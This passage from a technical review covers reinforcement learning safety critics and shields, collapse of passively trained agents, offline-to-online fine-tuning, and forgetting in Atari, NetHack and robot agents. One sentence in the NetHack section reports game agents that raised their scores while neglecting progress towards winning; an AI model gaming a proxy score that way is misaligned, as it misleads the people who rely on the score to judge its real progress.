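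Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, scaled the idea up to a humanoid robot with 29 joints that has to keep its body away from a person. Their critic estimates the worst harm that will follow an action even if the robot does its best afterwards:

Q(s, a) = max { h(s), min Q(s′, a′) }

where h(s) is the harm in the present state, positive if the state is unsafe, and the minimum is over the next actions. A second network then changes the task policy's action as little as it can while keeping Q at or below zero. In a simulated walking task, the robot reached a safety rate of 99.95% and kept 97% of the return it earned without the filter. If no safe action exists, the filter moves towards the least harmful one. After a strong push, the robot gave up its balance and fell away from the person. This is closer to competence in the rare region than intrinsic fear gets, because the safety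 network trains on what to do when avoidance has failed.

### How the protection goes stale

A critic that keeps training faces the same loss of data as the policy it protects. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) describe how a four-legged robot falls less often as its policy improves, so the critic can forget the ways of falling it has already seen. Ju and colleagues keep safe and unsafe transitions in separate buffers and draw a fixed share of every batch from each, much as intrinsic fear does. In simulation, the robot completed more runs with their method than with ordinary training or a shield that looks one step ahead, under both random action errors and external pushes.

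Old examples can also become misleading. The critic predicts whether the robot will fall within a set number of steps, which depends on how well the robot walks. A stumble that always made an early version fall may be harmless to a later one, but the stored example is still labeled as leading to a fall. A faster gait may also cause falls that look unlike any in the buffer. Predicting further ahead is harder. A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, worked best, while a horizon of 50 tended to make the shield too cautious and reduced performance.

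Ju and colleagues use several critics and measure their disagreement, σ. When the proposed action u₀ fails the safety condition aᵀu ≥ c, the shield changes it to

u = u₀ + a (c − aᵀu₀) / (aᵀa + σ²/κ)

where a is the direction that most increases predicted safety and κ is a constant. If aᵀa and σ²/κ are both 1, the shield makes only half the correction it would make if the critics agreed. Disagreement is likely to be greatest in unfamiliar states, where the robot may need the correction most. The shield partly makes up for this by giving more weight to the most pessimistic critics.

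A critic can be wrong about the task policy even if it forgets nothing. The critics in some shields learn mainly from the actions of a cautious safety policy. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) points out that such a critic has rarely been trained on the actions it must evaluate, which are the ones the task policy proposes. *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* (2026) reports a shield that switched to a backup policy whenever the predicted chance of success fell below 99%. The actual success rate was still below 99%, probably because the task policy reached states missing from the critic's training data.

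In one case, a safety filter may have increased failures. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) tested filters that estimate danger using a learned model of the environment. One task policy, trained to imitate 200 safe demonstrations, failed in 44% of runs without a filter and in 51% with an ordinary one. A filter that also treated unfamiliar situations as dangerous cut failures to 15%, but the share of runs that the robot left unfinished rose from 4% to 28%.

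Recovery policies can also have too little practice. Thananjeyan and colleagues found that in most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred. They considered this encouraging because the robot could call for human help once the recovery policy took over, but it also means the critic had detected the danger and the recovery policy couldn't escape it. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) found the same on a version of Cart-Pole, where every mistake happened after the safety policy had taken over. It took over too late, in states where it seemed to have had little training. The best safety policy made no mistakes in three runs and the worst made more than 25, so the results depended heavily on the training the policy had received beforehand.

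A shield also changes what the task policy learns. When the recovery policy overrides an action, Thananjeyan and colleagues record the result as if the task policy's proposal had caused it. Without this relabelling, the agent rarely completed its task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, instead recommends learning from the action the agent carried out. The choice matters most if someone later removes the shield. With relabelling, the task policy learns what its proposals lead to while the shield is present, so a proposal to drive into a wall may look harmless because the shield always prevents the crash.

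In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) trained simulated robots to share a space while a filter corrected any action that would cause a collision. When they removed the filter, robots trained with a standard algorithm collided in 98% of episodes. The filter had hidden the consequences of the robots' unsafe proposals and had kept near-collisions out of the training data. The paper's method trains robots on the corrected actions, and also on the filter's output for thousands of artificial near-collisions that the robots never have to experience. With local sensors and no filter, these robots had no collisions in 1,800 episodes, but versions that observed the whole scene collided in 7% to 8% of episodes in the most crowded setting.

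Leaving the safety filter in place avoids that problem. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) recommends training and deploying the policy with the same filter, and argues that doing so need not reduce the performance the agent can eventually reach. The agent's safety still depends on the filter staying accurate.

If engineers have a model of the environment, they can calculate the shield instead of training it, so it doesn't rely on experience that could be forgotten. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this in a gridworld where the agent can slip into lava. The program calculates the risk of every action in every state and removes actions whose risk exceeds a chosen limit, such as 1%. Shielded agents had only a few violations, while an unshielded agent reached a reasonable score but kept slipping into the lava throughout training.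 The calculated risks depend on the model's accuracy, so if the floor becomes more slippery than the model assumes, the shield will keep allowing moves that are no longer safe until someone corrects the model.

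## Good agents that decay when trained on their own fixed behaviour

An agent that overrates a dangerous action can correct the mistake by taking the action and recording what happens. Lipton and colleagues' agents learned this way each time they fell, but they always forgot the lesson later. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) describes agents that could not correct themselves this way, because they kept learning but their actions no longer affected the data. Even agents that began near their best performance soon became much worse.

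### Two learners, one of them acting

The design comes from a 1963 psychology experiment in which Richard Held and Alan Hein coupled two young animals so that both saw the same things but only one controlled where the pair moved. Only that animal developed adequate vision.

Ostrovski and colleagues' tandem learning setup uses two neural networks with the same structure but different random starting weights. The active agent plays an Atari game, fills a replay buffer and learns from it. The passive agent trains on the same batches in the same order, but it plays only during tests, and those games never enter the buffer. Both agents were Double DQNs, a variant of the deep Q-network that reduces overestimation. Training lasted 200 million steps, with a test after every million.

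Across 57 Atari games, the passive agent generally did much worse than the active agent, even though both trained on the same data. The gap also appeared in simpler games and in classic control tasks. After 100 million steps, the two agents' highest-valued actions differed in more than 75% of the states in the data, on average. The agents gave similar values to the actions the active agent usually took, but their values for other actions differed more. In about 12 of the games, the passive agent strongly overestimated some values, and the overestimates grew with training.

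### Training a copy of a good agent

The two agents in that experiment started with different weights, so a small early difference might have grown into a large one. A forked version of the experiment rules this out. The researchers trained one agent normally and then copied it. They froze the original, which kept playing, and continued training the copy on the data the original recorded. The copy started with the same weights as the agent that produced its data, and it only had to stay as good as it already was.

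In all but the easiest games, the additional training destroyed a skill the copy had started with, and its score fell rapidly. Pong, one of the exceptions, has only three actions, and in many states a wrong one does no lasting harm.

The researchers also tried freezing the replay buffer instead of the policy, so the copy trained on a fixed set of a million transitions from many successive versions of the agent. It still collapsed, but more slowly than when it trained on unlimited data from one frozen policy. This is probably because different versions prefer different actions, so their combined data covers more actions.

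### Ruling out other causes

Q-learning learns from its own estimates (bootstrapping), so one overestimate can spread to earlier states. To test whether this caused the failure, the researchers trained the passive agent on the active agent's targets. The passive agent no longer overestimated values relative to the active one, but its scores improved only slightly.

They also tested whether the cause was Q-learning's assumption that the action with the highest estimated value comes next. In one forked experiment, the copy used SARSA, which estimates the value of the policy that produced the data. In another, the copy used no bootstrapping and learned by regression to predict the returns the frozen agent had received. Its prediction error fell, but its play collapsed just as badly. When the researchers gave the copy new random weights, it again learned to predict the returns but never played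 better than chance.

The regression result is the strongest evidence in the paper because it leaves few possible causes other than the network and the data. A network can accurately predict a policy's results and still be useless for choosing actions, since choosing requires comparing the policy's usual actions with ones it rarely took.

The table shows what happened when the researchers changed other parts of the tandem experiment.

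| Change | Effect on the gap between the agents |
|---|---|
| Active agent takes more random actions | Smaller |
| Game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the chosen one | No substantial change |
| Larger replay buffer for the passive agent | Slower decline, but still a substantial gap |
| More updates on the same data | Larger |
| Wider networks | Smaller |
| Deeper networks | Larger |
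| Passive agent learns the active agent's values for all actions | Much smaller, and gone in some games |
| Passive agent trains only the last layer and shares the rest | Gone |

Randomness in the agent's actions helped, but randomness in the game, which adds no new actions to the data, did not. Extra updates hurt the passive agent, so it wasn't simply undertrained. The results on width and depth come from small control tasks such as Cart-Pole, and Ostrovski and colleagues only speculate about why depth hurts. In the forked experiment, too, training just the last layer greatly reduced the decline, but training even a few layers was almost as harmful as training them all.

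In a final test, both agents played and kept their own buffers, and the passive agent trained on a mixture of data from both buffers. When 10% to 20% of its data came from its own play, the gap between the agents shrank substantially. With an even mixture, the gap disappeared. An agent that overrates an action will take it, and the poor result then enters its data.

Ostrovski and colleagues conclude that the main cause is poor data coverage combined with a network that extrapolates wrongly beyond the data. Bootstrapping amplifies the errors but isn't needed to produce them. Their working conjecture is that deep reinforcement learning for control is "unstable on (almost) any fixed data distribution" unless it is restrained, for example by strong regularisation. Their experiments support this mainly for networks that choose actions by comparing estimated values.

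### Untried actions in familiar states

Suppose a game has six actions and the frozen agent explores with ε = 0.01. In any state, each action other than the agent's greedy action then makes up 0.01/6 of the data, or about 0.17%. Training on the greedy action also shifts the estimated values of the other five, and very little data corrects them. Because the copy always takes the action with the highest estimated value, its behaviour changes if even one of the five is overestimated enough to rank first. If each of the five has an independent 10% chance of ranking above the original greedy action, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.

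This is related to losing competence in unvisited states, but distinct from it. The copy fails from the usual starting position, in states that fill its training data, but the data don't include the other actions it could take there. A wrong action can then lead to a state the frozen agent never enters, where the copy has no recent data about any action. The experiments measured only the combined effect on the score, so they don't show how much of the loss happened in familiar states and how much in unfamiliar ones.

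A log can therefore contain a million examples of a state and still lack the information an agent needs there. For example, a record of careful driving past parked cars includes very few cases of steering towards them.

### What a log has to cover

Learning from a fixed log without acting is called offline reinforcement learning. Its theory measures how well a log covers a chosen target policy with a coverage coefficient:

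C = max d(s, a) / μ(s, a), over all states s and actions a

Here d(s, a) is how often the target policy visits state s and takes action a, and μ(s, a) is that pair's share of the log. In *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) use the best policy as the target. If the best policy also produced the log, C = 1.

One hazard can determine the coefficient C. Suppose a vehicle following the best policy meets black ice once in 1,000 steps and always brakes gently. The log comes from a driver who met ice once in 100,000 steps and braked gently in half of those cases. The ratio for gentle braking on ice is 0.001 / 0.000005 = 200, so C is 200 even if every other ratio is below 2. A log of a million transitions would contain about five examples of the correct response.

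For a pessimistic method, Rashidinejad and colleagues proved that the shortfall from the best possible return grows at most in proportion to

√(S C / ((1 − γ)⁵ N))

where S is the number of states and N the number of transitions in the log. (This leaves out logarithmic factors and applies unless C is extremely close to 1.) A log with C = 200 therefore needs 100 times as many transitions as one with C = 2 to get the same guarantee. If the log contains no gentle braking on ice, C is infinite and there is no guarantee.

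However, if the best policy never encounters ice, d is zero there and the ice has no effect on C. A log with no data from ice can then have a coefficient of 1, but the guarantee doesn't apply if something pushes the vehicle onto ice.

A stricter requirement, all-policy coverage, limits the ratio for every policy, including bad ones. Che (2025) explains in *A Tutorial* why this is rarely practical. In Go, some policy can reach almost any position, so the amount of data needed grows with the number of positions. Even all-policy coverage may not be enough if the log contains isolated transitions. Some tasks are then unsolvable for any algorithm with a reasonable amount of data, even when its model can represent every policy's values exactly. This obstacle disappears when the log contains complete trajectories.

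In the forked experiment, the copy's starting policy had produced the data, so the data covered that policy perfectly. Imitating the recorded actions would have preserved the skill, but a value-based agent also compares its policy with alternatives that the data barely cover. In the six-action example, the ratio is about 600 for an alternative that departs from the favourite action once. It rises to about 600⁵, or 78 trillion, for one that departs five times in a row, if nothing else leads to the same state.

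### What pessimism can and cannot supply

Offline methods usually deal with poor coverage by lowering the values of actions the log doesn't support. In the simplest version, the agent subtracts a penalty that shrinks as the number of examples, n, grows. If the penalty is 4/√n, an action with an average return of 5 over 10,000 tries scores 4.96, while one with an average of 6 over four tries scores 4. The agent chooses the well-tested action because the other's higher average could be luck.

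Counting is impractical with camera images or continuous actions. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) instead adds a term to the loss:

α × (average Q of the policy's actions − average Q of the logged actions)

Minimising this term lowers the values of actions that the policy favours but that are missing from the log. The weight α sets how pessimistic the agent is. Other methods keep the policy close to the logged behaviour, as TD3+BC did for the robot arm that pushed a disk. Either approach can stop the agent from rating an untried action highest merely because the network has extrapolated badly.

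Neither approach can find a correct response that is missing from the log. Suppose every logged encounter with ice shows a driver accelerating or steering sharply, with a return of −10, while gentle braking would have returned −1. A pessimistic agent may rate braking below −10 because nobody tried it. An agent that stays close to the data will copy one of the two bad responses. If the log contains no ice at all, a count-based penalty is the same for every action and can't rank them. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 survey, explains more generally that if the log lacks a state the best policy would visit, no algorithm can reliably improve on the logged behaviour there. Like intrinsic fear, pessimism may help an agent avoid such a state without teaching it how to get out.

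Setting α is also difficult when some regions have much less data than others. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Imbalanced Datasets*, Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) trained CQL on a log from a grid of four rooms. The first room had plenty of data, mostly from poor attempts, while the last had only a few examples of nearly perfect behaviour. With α = 5, the agent got out of the first room but failed in the last, where its value estimates were inaccurate. With α = 20, it succeeded in the last room but copied the poor behaviour in the first. The agent needed less pessimism where data were plentiful and more where they were scarce.

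### Resampling an unbalanced log

Jiang and colleagues also found that CQL's scores in a maze fell as the log it trained on became more unbalanced, and that prioritised replay lowered the scores further. They suggest that resampling makes the log look as if a different policy had produced it, and an offline agent cannot collect new data to correct the resulting errors. But leverage replay did help with fixed logs, so the result doesn't rule out resampling in general.

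Recent results are also mixed. In *Mining the Long Tail*, Guillen-Perez (2025) trained CQL agents on more than 100,000 recorded driving scenarios and tested them on 1,000 others in a simulator. With uniform sampling, the agent collided in 16% of tests. Adding imitation of the recorded drivers reduced this only to 14%. The most successful method trained five imitation models on different parts of the data, then oversampled the moments on which they disagreed. Collisions fell to 5.5%, and the share of successful drives rose from 63.5% to 81%. Oversampling rare driver actions, such as emergency braking, reduced collisions to 6.5%.

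Guillen-Perez calculated these scores before training, whereas prioritised replay keeps changing its sampling as the agent's errors change. This may explain part of the difference from Jiang and colleagues' result. The study reports averages over all the test scenarios, so it doesn't show how much the agents improved on the rarest events.

In robot imitation, *Beyond the Majority* (2026) found no benefit from sampling tasks with few demonstrations more often. It sampled each task in proportion to n^q, where n is the number of demonstrations. With q = 0.5, a task with 5 demonstrations alongside one with 50 would receive 24% of the training instead of 9%. The robot's success rate was 26.5% with ordinary sampling and 25.1% with this method. *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets* (2025) shows that giving every example equal weight biases a robot towards frequent behaviour.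 The two results are compatible, because repeating a few demonstrations adds no variety. The driving log was much larger, so even an unusual manoeuvre may have appeared in many different settings.

### When an offline agent begins to act

An offline agent often gets worse at first when it starts acting and learning from its own data, even though an agent's own data removed the gap in the tandem experiment. In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024) trained agents offline on a simulated kitchen task, then discarded the offline data and let them continue learning from their own actions. Agents trained with CQL or implicit Q-learning, another common method, fell to nearly 0% success and did not recover.

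Zhou and colleagues kept the old log for measurement and found that the network's prediction error on it grew sharply, while its error on the agent's new data stayed small. The damage therefore couldn't be detected from the new data. The researchers didn't start the agent in the old states, so they didn't directly test how it would act there.

Pessimistic value estimates from offline training contribute to the drop. Suppose the agent reaches a new state whose true value is 5 but whose estimated value is −50. With no immediate reward and γ = 0.99, the target for the action that led there is −49.5, so a reasonable action looks terrible. The error spreads to earlier states, and the policy may lose its original skill before new data correct the values.

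Their remedy is to let the frozen offline policy act for 5,000 steps before any updates, and then train without pessimism. In their tests, this learned faster and reached higher scores than existing methods, including those that kept the log. Cho, Im and colleagues (2026), in *ANCHOR*, found it less reliable. Changing the length of this warm-up didn't consistently prevent an early collapse, and neither did limiting changes to the Q-function. They therefore limited changes to the policy, by training it to maximise

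E[Q(s, a)] − β × KL(π, π_off)

where KL measures how far the current policy π has moved from the offline policy π_off. The weight β falls steadily to zero. Across six robot tasks, this greatly reduced the early drop and gave the best average final success rate. Keeping β fixed also protected the early skill but could limit later improvement. When the offline policy was poor, the method made less difference because there was little to protect.

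Staying close to earlier behaviour works only if the reference doesn't change along with the agent. Some offline agents contain a separate model that imitates the actions in the log. Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) found in *Freeze, Don't Clone* that once the log is gone, further training makes this model imitate the agent's own recent, narrower behaviour and forget the alternatives it was supposed to preserve. Freezing the model raised final success from 0.40 to 0.85 on a task with two cubes and from 0.19 to 0.71 on a task in which a four-legged robot moves a ball. Making the imitation weaker or stronger did not prevent the collapse.

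Freezing the model worked only when it could represent several distinct actions for one state. A simple Gaussian policy, which has a single peak, collapsed even when frozen. A frozen model is also limited to what it learned from the log, so it can't provide a response to a hazard missing from that log.

Another option is to keep replaying the log. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2025) proposes preserving the offline policy if it earns more than the average return in the log, and replaying the log if it earns less. This rule's prediction was correct in 45 of 63 combinations of task, data and training method, and the opposite of the result in 3. In the other 15, the mismatch was smaller, such as a tie where the rule predicted a winner.

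The rule has a drawback for rare hazards because it rates logs by their return. A log of deliberate crashes and failed recoveries has a very low return, but it may be the only source of data about those states. Li and colleagues acknowledge that coverage may also matter and leave it for later work.

The early drop can be temporary. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* (2025) found that fine-tuning with implicit Q-learning lowered performance in most of its simulated movement tasks. When it extended training on one of them, a hopping robot, to a million steps, the score dropped drastically, then recovered and exceeded its starting level. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured recovery in 24 runs of its own method. The median time was 12,000 steps, and every run recovered within 38,000,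 which would take a little over an hour at the ten decisions a second used in an earlier example. The paper suggests keeping the offline policy as a fallback until performance recovers.

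## Game agents that lose later levels while practising early ones

In many games and robot tasks, an agent can practise a later stage only after it has learned to get through the earlier ones. Its training data therefore change as it advances, even though the task stays the same, and learning about one stage can damage what the agent knows about another. *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games* (Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues, 2020) tests whether this damage explains why game agents stop improving.

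### Restarting from the place where an agent got stuck

The main example was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple of connected rooms full of traps, keys and treasure. The agent was Rainbow, a deep Q-network with improvements such as prioritised replay, and it received a bonus reward for reaching unfamiliar states. Its score rose quickly to about 6,600 and stayed there no matter how long it trained.

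In their Memento experiment, the researchers copied the stuck agent's network and started every episode of the copy from the position where the first agent had stopped. The copy had its own weights and trained only on what happened after that point, so its learning could not damage the first agent's ability to reach that position. The copy reached scores of up to 14,500. An agent with new random weights also got past 6,600 from the same position.

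Across all the Atari games, the copies of Rainbow improved on the original in 75% of games, with a median gain of 25%. With plain deep Q-networks, the median gain was 17%. Doubling Rainbow's training time instead raised its median score by only 3.3%. Doubling the network's capacity raised it by 7.4% according to the paper's main text, but not at all according to an appendix.

The copies had advantages besides separate weights. The original agent had already got past the sticking point, since its replay buffer contained experience from beyond it, but it had to play through the earlier part each time to collect more. A copy spent all its time beyond that point and could specialise in a single starting position. When copies started from many different positions instead, the median gain fell to 11.9%.

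In a separate test, the researchers measured interference directly. They divided four games into segments by score, because a change in score often marks a milestone such as picking up a key. They trained the network on transitions from one segment, kept the target values fixed, and measured how the prediction errors changed in every segment. In Pong, training on one segment usually reduced the errors in the others. In Montezuma's Revenge, training on any of the first five segments increased the errors in the other four. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to break bricks, training on later segments harmed predictions in earlier ones more than the other way round.

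The Memento copies improved their scores in Montezuma's Revenge and Breakout but not significantly in Pong, which supports interference as a cause of the plateaus. The prediction-error test would be weaker evidence without these gains, because larger errors don't always change which action an agent chooses.

### How one game becomes a sequence of tasks

If a game has ten rooms in a row and the agent gets through each with probability 0.5, it reaches the sixth room in 0.5⁵, or about 3%, of its episodes. If it improves to 0.9 per room, it reaches the sixth room in 59% of them. Data from that room become more common solely because the agent has improved.

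Fedus and colleagues saw such shifts in the batches that Rainbow drew from its buffer. Early in training, the batches came almost entirely from the first segment of Montezuma's Revenge. Later they contained a mixture, then mostly the last segment, and then the balance shifted back and forth. Prioritised replay contributes to these swings, but they can also occur with uniform replay, because an agent that stays in a newly discovered region fills its buffer with data from it.

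Shuffling the examples can prevent forgetting when a network is trained on several known tasks, but a game agent has no data to shuffle in from rooms it hasn't reached. Shen and colleagues used language models to measure the effect of order alone. They saved the successful answers that a model produced during reinforcement learning, then trained two fresh copies of the model on those answers, one in the original order and one in shuffled order. The copy trained in the original order forgot more in all six of their settings. On one set of mathematics problems, its success rate on each problem peaked at an average of 15.6 percentage points above the start, then fell by an average of 7.9 points by the end. The shuffled copy gained 14.0 points and lost 3.6.

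### Skills that apply only later in the task

An agent may also start training with a skill it needs only in later stages. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, studied what happens to such skills during fine-tuning. They divide a task's states into close states, which the agent reaches easily from the start, and far states, which it can reach only through the close ones.

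In a state coverage gap, the agent performs well in the far states but has not learned to act well in the close ones. It must learn the close states first, and until then its new data contain nothing that maintains its skill in the far states.

An imperfect cloning gap occurs when the agent is a slightly flawed copy of an expert that can handle the whole task. The agent's small errors compound, as Ross and Bagnell predicted, so it seldom gets far. Most of its new data then come from states near the start, and the updates that correct its early errors can damage the later skills it copied from the expert.

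Wołczyk and colleagues show the effect of a state coverage gap in AppleRetrieval, a task with only two parameters to learn. The agent starts at home, walks right along a line to fetch an apple, then walks left to return. It observes a number o, which is −c on the way out and c on the way back, and it moves right with probability

σ(wo + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The researchers trained the agent on the return trip first and then on the whole task. Suppose c = 0.1 and training on the return trip produces w = −0.5 and b = −4.95. The agent then moves left 99.3% of the time on the way back but moves right only 0.7% of the time on the way out, because b dominates the result in both directions. To reach an apple 30 cells away within a 100-step episode, it needs to move right on about 65% of the steps. Each update from the outward trip changes b ten times as much as w, so the agent reaches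 65% at about w = −1.05 and b = 0.52. By the time it can get to the apple, it moves left on the return trip only 40% of the time, down from 99.3%.

If c = 1, an update from the outward trip adds to b exactly what it subtracts from w and does not affect the return trip. In the researchers' experiments, smaller values of c also caused more forgetting, as did a longer walk to the apple.

### Four ways to keep the old skills

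Wołczyk and colleagues compared four knowledge retention methods, three of which add a penalty to the training loss. In the formulas, π* is the old policy, π is the current one, and θ* and θ are their weights.

**Elastic weight consolidation** penalises changes to the weights:

Σ F_i (θ*_i − θ_i)², summed over all weights i

F_i estimates how strongly the old policy's actions depend on weight i. Changing a weight by 0.1 adds a penalty of 1 if F_i = 100, but only 0.01 if F_i = 1. The agent can therefore learn by changing the weights that mattered least to the old policy.

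The next two methods compare the policies' actions instead of their weights. They use the KL divergence, which for one state s is

KL(s) = Σ π*(a|s) log (π*(a|s) / π(a|s)), summed over all actions a

The divergence between the old and current policies is zero if they choose every action with the same probability. If the old policy chooses one action 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and the current policy chooses them equally often, the divergence is 0.37. If the current policy instead chooses the first action 10% of the time and the second 90%, the divergence is 1.76.

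**Imitation on stored states** (called behavioural cloning in the paper) uses a penalty equal to the average of KL(s) over a set of states saved from the old policy's training.

**Imitation on current states**, or kickstarting, uses the same formula but averages it over the states the current policy visits. Developers of language models use a similar penalty to keep a model close to a reference model during reinforcement learning.

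In **episodic memory**, the agent keeps a protected set of old transitions in its replay buffer and continues to train on them. This method needs no penalty, but it works only with algorithms that can learn from another policy's data.

Imitation on current states cannot directly protect a state the agent doesn't visit, because the penalty is an average that counts each state in proportion to its share of the visits. If far states make up one visit in 10,000, they add only 0.000176 to the penalty even when the agent has reversed its preferences in all of them. The method can still help indirectly, because an agent that changes little in close states will often change its shared weights less.

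That indirect help depends on the old policy acting well in the close states. In AppleRetrieval, the old policy walks left on the outward trip, so imitating it there would teach the agent to walk away from the apple.

### NetHack: a flawed copy of an expert

Their largest experiment used NetHack, a 1987 dungeon game that generates new levels each time it is played. The old policy was a neural network with about 33 million weights, trained to imitate AutoAscend, a program of handwritten rules, on 115 billion recorded transitions. The network scored 5,218 points on average. AutoAscend regularly explores deep into the dungeon, but the network rarely left the first level, so there was an imperfect cloning gap.

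Wołczyk and colleagues fine-tuned the network with reinforcement learning, using the increase in the game's score as the reward. The table shows the averages over 1,000 games for the final version of each agent.

| Training | Score | Dungeon level reached |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 776 | 1.06 |
| Fine-tuning alone | 647 | 1.02 |
| With elastic weight consolidation | 3,976 | 1.41 |
| With imitation on stored states | 7,610 | 1.70 |
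| With imitation on current states | 10,588 | 2.66 |

Fine-tuning alone cut the agent's original score by almost nine-tenths, leaving it slightly worse than an agent trained from scratch. Imitation on current states doubled the original score, a record for neural networks at the time. The comparison is imperfect because fine-tuning alone kept a bonus for varied actions that the runs with retention methods turned off, and this bonus could have contributed to the collapse.

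The researchers started the agents in far states to find out what they had lost. AutoAscend played until it first entered level 4 or Sokoban, a side level with a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes into pits. The researchers saved 200 of these games for each level and had every agent continue from them. On level 4, both forms of imitation consistently improved the agent's performance, while elastic weight consolidation helped only for a time. These tests measure competence from positions a strong player reached, and an agent that gets there by itself may have less health or worse equipment.

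The agent that imitated the old policy on current states struggled to keep its Sokoban skill because it met no Sokoban levels early in fine-tuning. The agent that used stored states kept practising the puzzle because AutoAscend's recorded games included it. This second agent still had the lower overall score, since the agents hardly ever reached Sokoban in full games, so choosing a method by score alone would have favoured the one that preserved the rarer skill less well.

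Another reason agents lose the Sokoban skill is that solving the puzzle earns no immediate reward. It unlocks equipment that helps later, but training that favours quick rewards does little to preserve the skill. Wołczyk and colleagues leave open how to tell which old behaviour is worth keeping.

NetHack's score is also an imperfect measure of progress. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) notes that expert players can win while deliberately keeping their scores low. Researchers still reward the score because wins are too rare for agents to learn from. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes agents that raised their scores while neglecting progress towards winning. In the 2024 experiments, however, the agent with the highest score also reached the deepest levels.

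Language models have since gone much further in NetHack. Kenny (2026), in *An LLM Beat NetHack*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won a full game on September 21, 2026, on its third attempt, using software it had written for itself. As far as Kenny could determine, this was the first recorded win by a language model agent.

Game agents can learn from experience without changing their weights. In *Agent Plasticity*, Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) let agents with frozen weights revise their own notes, tools and strategies after each round of games. Over 40 rounds of NetHack, Claude Opus 5.5's average score rose from about 2,000 to about 6,000, while two of the other five models got worse. Frozen weights rule out interference between states, but an agent can still lose a skill by making a bad edit to its notes, tools or strategies. In the board game Go, Claude Opus 5 improved substantially,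 but in the last round it introduced an error into one of its tools and its score dropped sharply.

### Montezuma's Revenge and a robot: practising the unfamiliar part first

Wołczyk and colleagues created a state coverage gap in Montezuma's Revenge by training an agent on Room 7 and the rooms after it, then fine-tuning it on the whole game from Room 1. Throughout fine-tuning, they tested the agent by starting it in Room 7. Without a retention method, its success rate there fell considerably. The rate began to recover when the agent reached Room 7 by itself, after about 20 million steps, but never returned to its original level. Imitation on stored states and elastic weight consolidation both kept the success rate close to that level.

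With imitation, the agent also reached a higher final score and visited a wider variety of rooms. When the researchers repeated the experiment with other starting rooms, imitation reduced the early loss in every case except Room 14.

In the robot task, a simulated arm had to complete four stages in one episode: hammer in a nail, push an object to a target, pull a bolt out of a wall, and push an object around a wall. The old policy always succeeded at the last two stages but had not learned the first two. Fine-tuning alone did no better than training from scratch. With imitation on stored states, the robot completed all four stages in 80% of episodes, or about 95% per stage. Keeping old data in the buffer was the second-best method, and elastic weight consolidation was third. Imitation on current states failed completely because it made the robot copy the old policy in the first two stages,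 which that policy had not learned.

To test whether the delay caused the forgetting, the researchers put the two familiar stages first. Fine-tuning alone then caused no forgetting and worked as well as the retention methods, sometimes slightly better. This is strong evidence that the delay was the cause, because the old policy, the training algorithm and the stages were the same and only the order had changed.

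The skills disappeared quickly. After 100,000 steps of fine-tuning, the success rate for pushing an object around the wall had fallen to zero, although the policy still gave high probabilities to the right actions in some states along the way. A skill that takes many steps can fail because of errors in a few states. The robot later relearned this stage but solved it differently.

Each stage had its own output layer, so practice on the first two stages probably caused the damage by changing the layers that all four shared. Forgetting showed no clear pattern across network sizes. Small differences between stages were enough to cause it. When the early stages were copies of the later ones with 0.1 added to every observation, the robot forgot part of its skill, and when the researchers added 1, it forgot everything. It's unclear how far this pattern extends. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual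 Reinforcement Learning* (Graham, 2023) found no statistically significant effect of task similarity alone in agents that kept their values in tables.

Imitation on only 100 stored states preserved enough of the robot's skill for good results, although the initial drop was larger. But the researchers knew which states mattered because they had created the gap themselves. They acknowledge that such states can be hard to identify, and that a retention method can hold an agent back if the old policy was poor.

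Kessler, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2021), in *Same State, Different Task*, studied a different problem, in which tasks have different goals and require different actions for the same observation. If turning left earns +1 in one task and −1 in the other, an agent that trains equally on stored data from both learns a value of 0, which is wrong for each. Replay cannot fix this, because the observation doesn't indicate which task the agent is doing. Their agent has a separate output layer for each task and uses the rewards it receives to choose between them.

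### How the choice of measure changes the result

The Room 7 test measured two things: how much skill the agent kept, and how well it recovered once it could practise again. These are different properties, and they can lead to opposite conclusions. Ashley, Ghiassian and Sutton (2021), in *Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?*, compared several measures:

- Retention is the accuracy on an old task after the network has learned a new one.
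- Relearning speed is the number of steps the network first needed to master a task, divided by the number it needs to master it again later. A network that took 80 steps at first and 20 the second time scores 4.
- Pairwise interference is the change in the error on example a after one update on example b:

PI = J(θ_after; a) − J(θ_before; a)

where J is the error. A positive result means that learning b made the network worse at a. In the earlier two-weight example, raising w₁ from 1 to 3 to fit the common state increased the squared error at the dangerous state from 0 to 1, so the pairwise interference was 1.

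Ashley and colleagues trained small networks to recognise two handwritten digits, then two others, then the first two again. They compared four standard optimisers, the algorithms that calculate how far each weight moves in an update. RMSProp had by far the best retention, but plain gradient descent had the best relearning speed, so the choice of best optimiser depends on which measure is used.

On pictures of clothing, the four networks' relearning speeds differed in much the same way as before, even though retention was below 0.001 with every optimiser. Retention alone would suggest that all four had forgotten equally.

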